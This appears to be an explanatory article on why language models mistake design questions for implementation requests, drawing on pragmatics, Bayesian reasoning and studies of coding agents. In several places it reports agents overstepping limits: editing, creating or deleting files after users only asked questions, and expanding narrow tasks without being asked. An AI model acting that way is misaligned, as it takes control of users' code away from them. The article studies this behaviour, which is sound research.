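# Misreading the task: when language models answer an implementation question instead of a design question

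## Design questions, implementation questions and how they get confused

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can mistake a question about what to build for a request to build it. When a person asks how to design something, hoping to weigh the choices first, the model may reply with code or a finished procedure that works but doesn't answer the question.

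Suppose a company lets its customers' programs send requests to its servers, and some send so many that the service slows down for everyone. An engineer there asks a model, "We need to limit how many requests each customer can send. How should we build it?" The usual remedy is a rate limiter, which counts each customer's requests and rejects the excess.

### Two answers to the same message

A colleague who took this as a request for advice might first ask whether a limiter is the right tool. In *Scaling your API with rate limiters*, which describes the limiters at the payments company Stripe, Tarjan writes that a limiter is appropriate if customers can slow their requests down without affecting the outcome. If they cannot, as with real-time events, the company mostly needs more capacity.

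If the customers can wait, the engineer then has to decide where to apply the limit. arc42's *Rate limiting*, a reference page on software architecture, favours the earliest point that can still distinguish callers, such as the gateway where requests enter. The engineer also has to decide what to count, since "each customer" could mean a company account, a single access key or a network address. Counting by address alone penalises everyone who shares an office's connection. Another decision is where to store the count. If the company runs several servers and each keeps its own count, a customer gets the allowance several times over. Open Government Products, a Singapore government software team, gives an example with two servers and a limit of ten, in which ten requests are counted as five on each server and neither blocks anything.

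The hardest question is what the limiter should do when its shared counter fails, since it must either let everyone in or keep everyone out. Tarjan explains that Stripe lets requests through so that a fault in the limiter does not take the service down. arc42 objects that this removes the protection exactly when traffic is high, though shutting everyone out can itself cause an outage. Its compromise is to block risky requests and let ordinary reads continue under a cautious local limit. Envoy's *Rate limit* documentation describes the behaviour as a setting in Envoy, a program that sits in front of a company's servers, so somebody has to choose. A good design answer would explain these trade-offs and then recommend one design, with reasons the engineer could object to. That design would count requests by account at the gateway, keep one shared tally, let all requests except logins through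 if the tally fails, and start with a plain cap on requests per second, which Tarjan ranks as by far the most important of Stripe's four limiters.

The implementation answer is a class, a self-contained unit of code, with a function that takes a customer's identifier and returns yes or no. It might well use a token bucket, Stripe's method. Each customer has a bucket of tokens that refills slowly, each request removes a token, and requests are rejected when the bucket is empty. There is nothing wrong with such code. Tarjan posted some in a separate file, ptarjan (2017), to accompany an article that explains when and why to use it.

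An engineer who receives only the class doesn't get the article. The class contains a decision on every point above, including what to count by, where to keep the tally and what to do when the tally is unavailable. But the engineer has to work those decisions out from the code, which doesn't show the alternatives. The reply also doesn't prompt the engineer to mention that the largest customer sends all its requests at midnight. Skipped design work can cause problems for a long time, as happened in a similar case that didn't involve language models. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, admitted in a design document that it had introduced limits for many years without a consistent strategy, and that the inconsistency hurt productivity and made new limits difficult to add.

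### Terms

A *design question* is about what to build or do, and why. The answer lays out options, trade-offs and a recommendation. An *implementation question* is about how to carry out something already decided, and the answer is code, steps or a finished product. A *reading* is one plausible interpretation of a request. The engineer's message has at least two readings, one as a design question and one as an implementation question.

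The *stated request* is what the words literally ask for, while the *underlying goal* is what the person wants to achieve by asking. The two can differ. In a test conversation from *SWE-Journey* (2026), an evaluation of coding assistants, a user wanted an extra prefix removed from some file names so that all the names matched. The model, Claude Opus 5, searched the code and stopped before changing anything. It wrote that stripping the prefix everywhere was "literally what you asked", but that keeping it everywhere would also make the names match, "which is your actual goal", and would preserve the folder information. It recommended keeping the prefix and asked for a decision. The user agreed and admitted to having had it backwards. The model had asked a *clarifying question*, which is a question put to the user before doing the work to settle which reading they mean. Both options were implementations,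 so this example is related to the design case but is not an instance of it. *Over-asking* is asking when the request is already clear, and *under-asking* is failing to ask when it is not.

An *underspecified request* is one whose words and context allow two or more readings that call for different answers. Researchers define the term differently. *LHAW* (2026), which tests AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on long jobs, uses it only for requests that lack information the agent needs to succeed, and classifies requests with several valid interpretations as "semantic ambiguity". *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction and adds that missing information is harder to notice than ambiguity, since a model can fill the gap with assumptions and still sound confident. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts both missing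 parts and ambiguous words as underspecification. This broader sense suits the engineer's message better, because the message leaves out which kind of answer the engineer wants.

A *silent misreading* is a coherent answer to a reading of the request that the person did not intend, given without mentioning that other readings were possible. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, sorts responses to vague queries by whether the assistant asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed the vagueness. A reply that opens "assuming you have already decided to count by account, here is a class" states its assumption. If the reply contains only the class, the assistant has shown no sign of noticing, but this is a silent misreading only if the engineer wanted advice, since a model that gives code to an engineer who wanted code has guessed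 correctly.

Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, puts that last point formally. Ambiguity is a property of a message. A misunderstanding needs a listener who actually arrives at the wrong meaning. Write *M* for the meaning the speaker sought to communicate and *M̂* for the meaning the listener reconstructs. A misunderstanding has occurred when

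*d*(*M*, *M̂*) ≥ *τ*

where *d* measures the distance between the two meanings and *τ* is the point at which the difference would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion. Abbaschian leaves *d* and *τ* without numerical values, so the formula clarifies the concept without measuring anything. Taking a request for advice as a request for code is over the threshold on any sensible setting. Taking "limit" to mean "cap" is not. The definition also leaves out whether anybody notices, which is what allows a misunderstanding to be silent.

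In an *XY problem*, a person wants goal X, assumes that method Y will achieve it, and asks only about Y. If one badly written database query is what slows the company's service, then the request limit is Y, and even excellent advice about limiters won't fix the slow service. XYBench is a set of test problems of this kind.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

"Build" can mean carrying out a whole project, including the planning, or only writing the code. "How" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to an approach or to steps. Clearer wording would help, but it would not supply the other information missing from the message.

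One of them is the purpose. The company may want to keep its servers up, stop people guessing passwords, or nudge heavy users towards a more expensive plan. These lead to different designs: arc42 recommends counting by account and by source for logins, but by key or by customer for partners' programs. *AM-Bench* (2026) suggests that agents need a clear goal more than clear constraints to complete a task. It removed or blurred one part of a task at a time before giving it to AI agents. When the goal was unclear, the completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions. When the constraints were unclear, it was only 2.1 points lower, although the agents violated those constraints far more often. Some of the drop for unclear goals comes from agents that paused to request information, which is hardly a fault, and none of the tasks were design questions.

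The engineer also did not say what form the answer should take. A paragraph, a comparison of options, a diagram or a code file could each answer "How should we build it?" *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes the same problem in conversations unrelated to design. One person asked for algebraic calculations and got a Python script to run when a number would have been enough. Others asked for images of their data and also got scripts.

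What the engineer means also depends on the stage of the work. If the team settled the design last week, the engineer is asking for code, but if nobody has thought about it yet, the same words are a request for advice. The engineer may also not know which they want. Abbaschian lists this among the origins of misunderstanding, describing a speaker who starts to express a meaning before it has settled. In that case, there is no intention for the model to recover, and a set of options may help the engineer form one.

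### How listeners work out what a speaker wants

People cope with messages this loose all day, mostly without noticing. In the philosopher Paul Grice's influential account of how they could do it, a listener assumes that the speaker is cooperating, which means contributing what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that stage. The contribution should be true, relevant and clear, and give enough information but not too much. The listener then works out what the speaker must have meant if they were cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) repeats his example of someone who remarks on being low on gas and hears that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the speaker thought the station was closed, so the first person infers, without being told, that the speaker believes it is open.

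The same reasoning turns questions into requests. Someone who asks "Could you close the door?" is asking you to close it. This is an *indirect request*, a request made through another act, here a question. Words and grammar alone don't determine which act it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, the speaker must intend the request and the listener must have a feasible way to recognize that intention, for instance because a request best explains why anyone would say such a thing. Sometimes the listener has no such way. If I ask whether you intend to quit smoking, you may hear a suggestion that you quit, but it is at least as plausible that I merely hope you will.

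A user who asks "How should we build it?" may want code, but a wish for advice would explain the question at least as well. In Grice's account, a listener would use the purpose of the conversation to decide between these readings, but a single message reveals little of that purpose. His account reconstructs how a listener could reason, so it provides a standard for judging a model's reading. It doesn't describe how the model arrives at that reading, which is through probabilities learned in training.

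Models sometimes treat a question as a request for changes. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions off partway through and had another AI model continue as the user. That model was told to ask only "how" and "why" questions and never to ask for a change. GPT-5.6 Terra still edited, created or deleted files in 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. DeepSeek answered one question about feasibility with "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." In another session, the user asked Kimi for a better way to handle part of a project. Kimi edited the file, although its written reasoning included the line "This is a question, but it might be inviting a solution" and a guess that the user wanted an explanation or options, and possibly implementation.

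This is close to direct evidence on design questions, although the test also included questions about why existing code was slow or worked as it did. The counts are probably too high as a measure of changes to the program itself, because the judge's rules also counted edits to comments, notes and similar files. A human checker agreed with the automated judge on 7 of 10 sampled verdicts, and all three disagreements concerned such edits.

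### Other failures, and the same failure in reverse

Misreading differs from factual error because an answer to a misread question can contain no mistakes. A model that tells the engineer to keep a separate tally on each of five servers, and promises an exact limit, has understood the question but got the engineering wrong. A model that refuses has understood the question and declined to answer. Sycophancy, or agreeing with a mistaken user, is also different. If the engineer adds that counting by network address will surely treat every customer fairly, and the model agrees, it has understood the question but given a pleasing answer instead of a true one. Adding "I want to compare the options first" would not help in any of these cases, but it may be enough to correct a misreading.

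Misreading a request also differs from breaking an explicit instruction. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, has separate categories for misinterpreting a request that is open to interpretation, disregarding something the developer literally stated, and doing work nobody requested. If the engineer had written "no code yet", the finished class would count as a disregarded instruction. If the model had given sound advice and then also installed a limiter, the limiter would count as unrequested work. The study counts a misreading only when the developer visibly pushes back, so it misses cases where the engineer accepts the class and never learns what the choices were.

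A model can also make the opposite error and discuss design when the user wants an implementation. An engineer whose team has already agreed on a design may send the same message and get two pages on gateways and failure modes when they only needed the class. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's Claude models, describes a similar problem, in which a user who writes "can you suggest some changes" sometimes gets suggestions even if they wanted Claude to make the changes. The guide offers developers two instructions for setting the default. One has Claude implement changes and, where the intent is unclear, infer the most useful likely action and proceed. The other has Claude give only information and recommendations until the user explicitly asks for edits. The second would suit an engineer who is still choosing a design but frustrate one whose team has already chosen.

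## How a model settles on one reading of an ambiguous request

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the request and what it has written so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then selects one. This procedure doesn't require the model to work out what the person meant before it starts writing.

Seen from outside, the process has four stages: the request allows several readings, some are more likely than others, the reply commits to one, and the rest of the text builds on it. When the engineer asks "How should we build it?", the reply can commit in its opening words. A reply that starts "Here's a rate limiter class" will almost certainly continue with code, and one that starts "It depends what you want to protect" with a discussion. Each line becomes input for the next, so the model becomes less likely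 to switch to the other reading as the reply gets longer.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to compare readings. This doesn't always help. In the coding session described earlier, Kimi K3 wrote that the user had asked a question, but it edited the file anyway.

### Weighing the readings

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, describes how a listener ought to weigh the readings:

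P(reading | words) ∝ P(words | reading) × P(reading)

P(reading) is the *prior*, or how common that reading is before considering the wording. P(words | reading) is the *likelihood*, the chance that someone who meant that reading would have chosen these words. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The chance of each reading given the words is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products for all the readings.

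Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the people who bring a model this kind of problem want an implementation and 20% want design advice, and that those who want advice are twice as likely as the others to ask "How should we build it?"

| Reading | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Chance given the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 2/3 |
| Design | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 1/3 |

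The wording favours design, but implementation is still twice as likely. With equal priors of 0.5, the products would be 0.15 for implementation and 0.30 for design, and the chance of design would be 2/3. With the original priors, the wording would have to be four times as likely under design to make the two readings equally likely. An extra sentence can easily provide that much evidence. If the engineer adds "I want to compare the options first", and someone who wants advice is 30 times as likely to write the whole message as someone who wants code, the chance of design rises to about 88%.

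A model can estimate all these numbers correctly and still misread people. If it always picks the likelier reading, everyone who sends the original message gets code, including the third who wanted advice. Picking a reading at random in proportion to its probability would be worse, because the model would misread four messages in nine. Always picking the likelier reading is therefore the best policy if the model has to guess and all errors count equally, but the people it misreads are all asking design questions.

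### The car-wash question

Bayes' rule describes how a model should weigh the possible readings of a request, but a model may not follow it. Researchers have used a question about washing a car to study what influences a model's answer.

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. They responded to the short distance and missed the purpose of the trip, which was to get the car clean. This error is related to mistaking a design question for an implementation question, but it differs because the user wants the same kind of answer either way.

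Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, then put the question to 53 of them. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 chose "walk" on the first try. Over ten tries each, only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 was right seven times. Thirty-three models were never right, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, all the Llama and Mistral models and every Claude model except Opus 4.6. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% correctly chose "drive".

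A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the first try, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten later runs, it gave much the same argument but answered "walk".

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined what determines the choice. They directly measured the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" in seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would favour driving to the car wash equally strongly at every distance.

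None of the seven did. In each, the preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for coffee, and the need to bring the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount at every distance. Li and colleagues measured this drop at 2.0 to 10.1 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "walk" and "drive". Even a drop of 2.0 cuts the odds of "walk" about sevenfold. But six of the models favoured walking short distances so heavily that "walk" was still the more likely answer at 100 metres, and they switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B got the answer right because it barely favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away.

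Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds in Bayes' rule, so these models behaved as if the purpose were one more piece of evidence, when it should have determined the answer. If they treat the purpose of other requests the same way, an engineer's remark that the team is still deciding might make advice more likely without outweighing the effect of the word "build". This is an extrapolation, because Li and colleagues tested only practical choices like the car-wash one.

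#### What extra reasoning changed

The evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning fixes the problem. Chris Hay, an IBM scientist interviewed in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, said that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off, which implies that it should.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with a short prompt that made it work through STAR (situation, task, action, result). All 100 replies also mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model wasn't just choosing the safer answer. When the same instructions were part of the longer prompts of a working product, the success rate was 0% with one prompt and 30% with another. A model can also reach the correct answer while reasoning and then abandon it. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*,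 chorrocks describes a run in which DeepSeek R1 reached "drive" in its reasoning, began treating the question as a riddle, and answered "walk".

Using a stricter test, Li and colleagues found almost no benefit from asking models for more reasoning. They wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit that removes the hidden requirement, such as changing a couch to a lamp. A model passes only if its choice changes too. Their score runs from 0, for a model that ignores the requirement, to 1, for one that always responds to it correctly. Telling four models to think step by step changed their scores by 0.013 at most. Across three kinds of prompt, only one of twelve comparisons showed a reliable gain, of 0.041. Because the models were already running with their default reasoning settings, the experiment measured only the effect of an added instruction and didn't test what happens when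 reasoning is off.

#### How newer models do

Marina Danilevsky, another IBM researcher, said in the same article that people can no longer reproduce the failure at home because "it's been learned." That may be too optimistic even for the original question. In Opper's undated poll *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models answered "walk" and 12 answered "drive". In another Opper poll, *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, all six models answered correctly when the options were to walk or "take my car". Mentioning the car in the options may have helped, but the two polls used different sets of models.

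Models still make mistakes on less famous questions of the same type. Li and colleagues tested the July 2026 versions of ten models. When the hidden requirement was that an object had to be at the destination, the models chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 scored 47% on these questions. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

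The models also made the opposite mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 respected the hidden requirement essentially every time it applied, but in 18% of trials it also acted on a requirement that the edit had removed. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro told the paired versions apart better than the human raters did, and the difference was slight. Similarly, a model that answers every "how should we" message with a list of options would score perfectly on a test made up only of design questions, but it would frustrate anyone who wanted code.

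A model that misreads a request often knows the relevant fact. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that invite a calculation but rest on something impossible, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that had already fooled a model. GLM-5.1 went along with the request in 86.2% of the measured cases where it had recognised the problem. Models that had failed could often supply the underlying fact when asked about it without the surrounding task. Models can also detect that a request is ambiguous and still not ask about it.

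### Familiar sentence patterns

The grammatical form of a sentence can also influence a model's answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies *syntactic templates*, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" follows one such template. A model that has seen this template mostly in questions about countries may come to associate the template itself with countries. In the paper's example, a model still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question that follows the same template.

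To test this, the researchers gave extra training to three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 factual statements from four subject areas, each with its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on the same facts, sometimes using the pattern from another area. The statements were deliberately neutral, like "X has an established relationship with Y", so changing the pattern should not have changed the answer. But the largest model's score fell from 0.94 with the familiar pattern to 0.40 with one from another area. Replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the familiar pattern left the score at 0.93.

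This shows that models can learn to rely on a pattern at the expense of meaning, but the effect has limits. Zewe, in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, a news article from MIT, says that the models often gave the right answer even to complete nonsense. In the controlled experiment, they did so when words were replaced with their opposites, but they scored only 0.13 to 0.24 when the familiar pattern was filled with random words. The Paris example therefore makes the effect look stronger than it was in that experiment.

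Shaib and colleagues also found signs of it in models they had not trained. They asked GPT-4o to label the sentiment of short messages, with synonyms swapped into the instructions. It scored 0.69 with patterns that had worked for a given message before and 0.36 with patterns that had not. They call their GPT-4o results speculative because they can't confirm that its training included the data in question. They did not test reasoning models.

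The same thing could happen with "How should we build...?" If code usually follows that phrase in a model's training data, the model could favour an implementation regardless of the rest of the message. In terms of Bayes' rule, it would have learned the wrong likelihood. This cause is plausible for design questions but untested, because the study tested facts and labels, not the choice between advice and code.

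### Early assumptions that persist

A wrong first guess matters more when a model keeps it after more information arrives. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that models often do this.

Laban and colleagues took tasks that models normally receive in one complete message and split each into smaller pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, the user first says that a friend has sold his home and asks for his profit, then gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value in later messages. The six kinds of task were Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, maths problems, table captions and summaries. The researchers ran 15 models on about 100 instructions for each kind, ten times per condition, for more than 200,000 conversations.

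On average, the models performed 39% worse than when they got the original instruction at once. GPT-4.1, for example, dropped from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Models that received all the pieces together in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance, so breaking the instruction into pieces did not itself cause the drop. The models had not become much less capable, since their best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, deteriorated about as much as the others.

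Laban and colleagues attribute much of this to answering too soon. On the Python and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer during the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. On the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer in the very first turn, so there was nothing to compare. Later attempts also grew longer, with the final ones 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. That fits the idea that models patch an old answer when they should start again.

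The comparison by timing is only suggestive. Laban and colleagues sorted conversations after the fact and did not make any model wait, so harder tasks could account for part of the gap. Later first answers didn't always score higher, either. DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.4 when it first answered 60% to 80% of the way through a conversation, and 50.2 when it first answered in the final 20%.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the explanation. It argues that an early tentative answer isn't simply an error, and that the simulated users were unrealistically passive because they never corrected a wrong assumption. It attributes the trouble to models often taking the next message as approval of what they have already done. An engineer who receives a class and replies "we have about 200 customers" may be trying to return to the design, but the model could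 take the remark as a detail to add to the code. The first reading would persist under either explanation, but this one suggests checking what a follow-up message means rather than waiting longer before answering.

Newer models have improved unevenly. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (October 2026) tested eight models and found that spreading a task over several turns lowered average accuracy by 36.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell by a further 5.55 points if the user considered and accepted a change, or 8.06 points if the user considered and rejected one. Discussing an option can therefore confuse a model, which is a problem for design work, where people discuss options they will reject. On coding tasks, though, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn condition. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), users changed what they wanted partway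 through, and accuracy dropped by up to roughly 30% relative to single-turn accuracy.

Laban and colleagues had every first message state the overall aim, such as writing a function, so the models had to guess at details but not at the kind of answer the user wanted. When an engineer asks a design question, the model may also guess wrong about the kind of answer. It is still an open question whether that mistake is easier or harder to correct than a wrong guess about details.

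### Training and tools

Models may answer early because training has taught them to. Laban and colleagues point out that developers typically evaluate models on complete instructions in a single turn. Such tests can reward a full answer but usually not a clarifying question. If training follows the same pattern, it would favour models that start work immediately.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) offers some indirect support. It trained models to wait while information was missing, then to match at the final turn the answers they already gave when they received everything at once. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on tasks split across turns rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. The model evidently had the ability already, since the only answers it learned from were its own single-turn answers. When Laban and colleagues instead warned models that the conversation would probably run over several turns and leave things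 unspecified, performance rose by about 1%. So the habit responds much more to training than to instructions. That doesn't establish where the habit came from, because extra training can remove a habit whatever its origin.

Coding tools that can edit files and run commands could add to the problem, because they make action easy and their instructions often tell the model to complete tasks. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, found that models produced executable content even when the conditions set for doing so had not been met. The best and worst models were only 15 points apart, and longer reasoning helped little. Access to tools also does not seem to help models keep up with what a user wants. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, the drops in performance were particularly large in search and software engineering, even though the longer conversations allowed more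 tool calls. The paper suggests that the record of earlier tool use may distract the model.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the coding tool. In the coding sessions described earlier, models changed files after users had only asked questions, but nobody asked the same models those questions without the tools. A coding tool can also be a good reason to expect a request for code. If four in five messages sent through the tool are implementation requests, a prior of 0.8 is accurate, and the model that gives the engineer a class has made a reasonable but wrong guess.

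## Design questions answered with code in everyday software work

No published study reports how often coding assistants answer design questions with code. Developers complain about it, but their complaints can't show how common it is. Logs of real coding sessions also contain examples, but they mix design questions with other requests.

### What developers report

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In *One aspect of Cursor is absolutely broken*, an undated post on Cursor's forum, a developer describes asking the agent to assess some backward-compatibility code, which keeps older parts of a program working after a change, and saying that it seemed hacky. This is a design question because it asks whether an approach is sound. The agent replied that it was removing the code and updating 230 lessons. The files stayed unchanged only because the editor was in Ask mode, which blocks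 edits.

The developer then asked why the agent edits files in response to questions, and it replied that it assumes the user wants a fix. This reply is poor evidence of the cause, since the model generated it like any other text and the question already contained the accusation. Other users blamed the choice of model. One wrote that GPT-4.1 and the Codex models answer questions without making unrequested changes. Models do seem to differ. In Lim and Neo's test, Kimi K3 changed files about five times as often as GPT-5.6 Terra.

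Sometimes the tool may be responsible for unrequested edits. In *Integrated AI just destroys code?!*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a user reports asking the built-in assistant a question and finding that it had applied made-up changes to several files. An Apple engineer replied that the user might have turned on a setting that applies changes automatically. If so, the model may only have offered code as part of its answer, which the tool then applied to the files.

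Users can also be wrong about what they have told the tool to do. In *Cursor chat is continuously generating output without prompting*, a user believed that Cursor had switched itself out of Ask mode. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that the logged request had been in Agent mode from the start, and that this mode "is designed to take action" and may edit code even when the user is only asking a question.

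Undoing an unwanted edit can also remove useful code. In *How to stop Gemini 3 Pro from aggressively rewriting code without permission?*, a developer describes asking the model to explain part of a new block of code before accepting it. The model edited the block again. Rejecting the second edit would have discarded the whole block, including the part the developer wanted to keep.

In *Why does "Ask" create code?*, however, one user defends code as a useful reply to "What are my options for implementing" a feature. Forums also overrepresent problems, because people rarely start a thread to report that an agent answered a question normally.

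Companies that make coding agents distinguish between asking and instructing. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, a question about a codebase might only require gathering information, while a bug fix also requires making changes and checking them. Claude decides which steps a message requires. At least one other coding agent has instructions that separate inquiries, which call for analysis or advice, from directives, which call for action. A model with such instructions may still misclassify a message.

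### What session logs show

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and used a model to sort the users' messages by purpose. The most common specific purpose was understanding existing code, at 18.2%, compared with 12.1% for creating new code. In a quarter of the sessions, people wrote all the code they saved to the project, and the agent only helped with other work. Using a coding tool is therefore weaker evidence that someone wants code than it may appear.

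The categories did not include design, so a message like "How should we build it?" would have to go under understanding, creating or "other", which held 31.5% of messages. The data therefore can't show how many design questions people asked or what answers they got.

Users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or pushed back after 50.2% of messages, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Neither figure measures how often the agent misread the task, because pushback includes reports that the code doesn't work, and many requests need no clarification.

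Interruptions at the end of planning are closer to the design case. An agent makes a particular tool call when it finishes planning and is about to start coding. This call accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls in the data but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupted. Baumann and colleagues point out that these users interrupted before the agent had changed any code. Some may have wanted to keep discussing the design, but others may have disliked the plan, and a finished plan is a natural point at which to object.

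The logs probably miss some of the worst cases, because a session may never enter the collection if the user abandons the agent's work entirely. This could happen when an engineer asks for design advice, gets code for a class instead, and closes the window.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what an agent had done. In 10.20% of them, the agent had gone beyond the request. Agents in this group repeatedly treated a discussion question or a request for an explanation as permission to change code, or expanded a narrow task. The study gives no separate figure for either pattern. Agents misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of episodes, some of which are also counted in the 10.20%.

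In one episode, a developer asked an agent "why is slide 2 showing landscape". The agent changed the slides to 4:3, which it described as portrait, but the developer had wanted the whole presentation in 16:9 landscape. The developer was asking for an explanation rather than a design decision, but the agent made a similar mistake by treating a question as an instruction. It also guessed wrong about what to fix.

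In another case, a developer asked, "could we paginate?", and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. The developer then had to ask how to reach the next page. The developer probably did want something built, but the agent made the design choice between numbered pages and endless scrolling without presenting the alternative.

The study also shows how hard it is to count misreadings when developers don't visibly object. Its first pass flagged 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass removed nearly half. In about 2,000 of the discarded records, an agent did something unrequested and the developer didn't visibly object. Some of those developers may have welcomed the extra work, and researchers can't tell from a log which ones the agent misread.

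The problem showed some sign of improvement between February 2025 and April 2026, when the overall rate of such episodes per user message fell, as did the share in which agents went beyond the request. It had not disappeared by November 2026, when Lim and Neo published their test.

#### The nearest thing to a rate

Across the three models in that test, agents changed files in 52 of 300 sessions in which the simulated user only asked questions. The human checker did not count edits to comments and notes. By that standard, a little over half of the 52 would remain, or about one in ten of the 300 sessions. This estimate is rough because it is based on the ten sessions the checker reviewed.

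In the most serious case, which did involve design, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen to continue silently after a failure instead of stopping the run, and whether that would create a duplicate task. Kimi agreed with both criticisms and edited three files, adding a change the user had never mentioned. The user might have wanted to hear the reasons for the original choice before deciding whether to reverse it.

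The figure of one in ten would not carry over to design questions in general. Lim and Neo did not report results by type of question, and their examples range from why something is slow to "How do we implement feature X in our codebase?", which a real user could easily mean as a request for code. They also chose sessions in which an agent had written all the saved code, so an edit was more likely to be welcome than elsewhere. They told the models to "make the smallest change that correctly accomplishes the user's request", which suggests some change is needed.

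The three sets of results also come from overlapping groups of developers. Lim and Neo took all 100 of their starting sessions from SWE-chat, and 5,785 of the 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* came from an early version of it. All three therefore over-represent developers who work on public projects and are willing to share their logs.

Agents also make unnecessary changes when they have understood the request. Bug reports can stay open after the bug has been fixed, so *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* tested five models on 200 tasks that required no code change. The models proposed undesirable changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the problem first helped only partly. These users had asked for a fix, so the models did not mistake a question for an instruction, but a general tendency to edit could make that mistake more likely.

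### Friction in ordinary conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger sample of 249,834 conversations held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, between April 25 and May 9, 2026. The sample excludes Claude Code, so it includes people who discuss software in a chat window but not those who use an agent to edit their files.

The researchers wrote definitions, Anthropic used a model to apply them to each conversation, and the researchers received totals for groups of similar conversations without reading the conversations themselves. They defined friction as anything that impedes or slows a user's progress towards a goal. The model first decided whether a conversation contained friction, then labelled its source and judged whether it was productive, unproductive or mixed. Productive friction leads to clarification, refinement or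 learning.

Friction appeared in 49.7% of conversations. This isn't a failure rate, because the definition includes rounds of clarification. A model that asked the engineer a sensible question about the rate limiter could add to the total. The sources break down as follows:

| Source | Share of conversations with friction | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| User | 19.4% | Almost entirely requests that leave out too much |
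| Model | 38.6% | Mostly limited ability (28.5%) and invented facts (8.3%) |
| Both | 42.0% | A request leaves out too much and the model misinterprets it |

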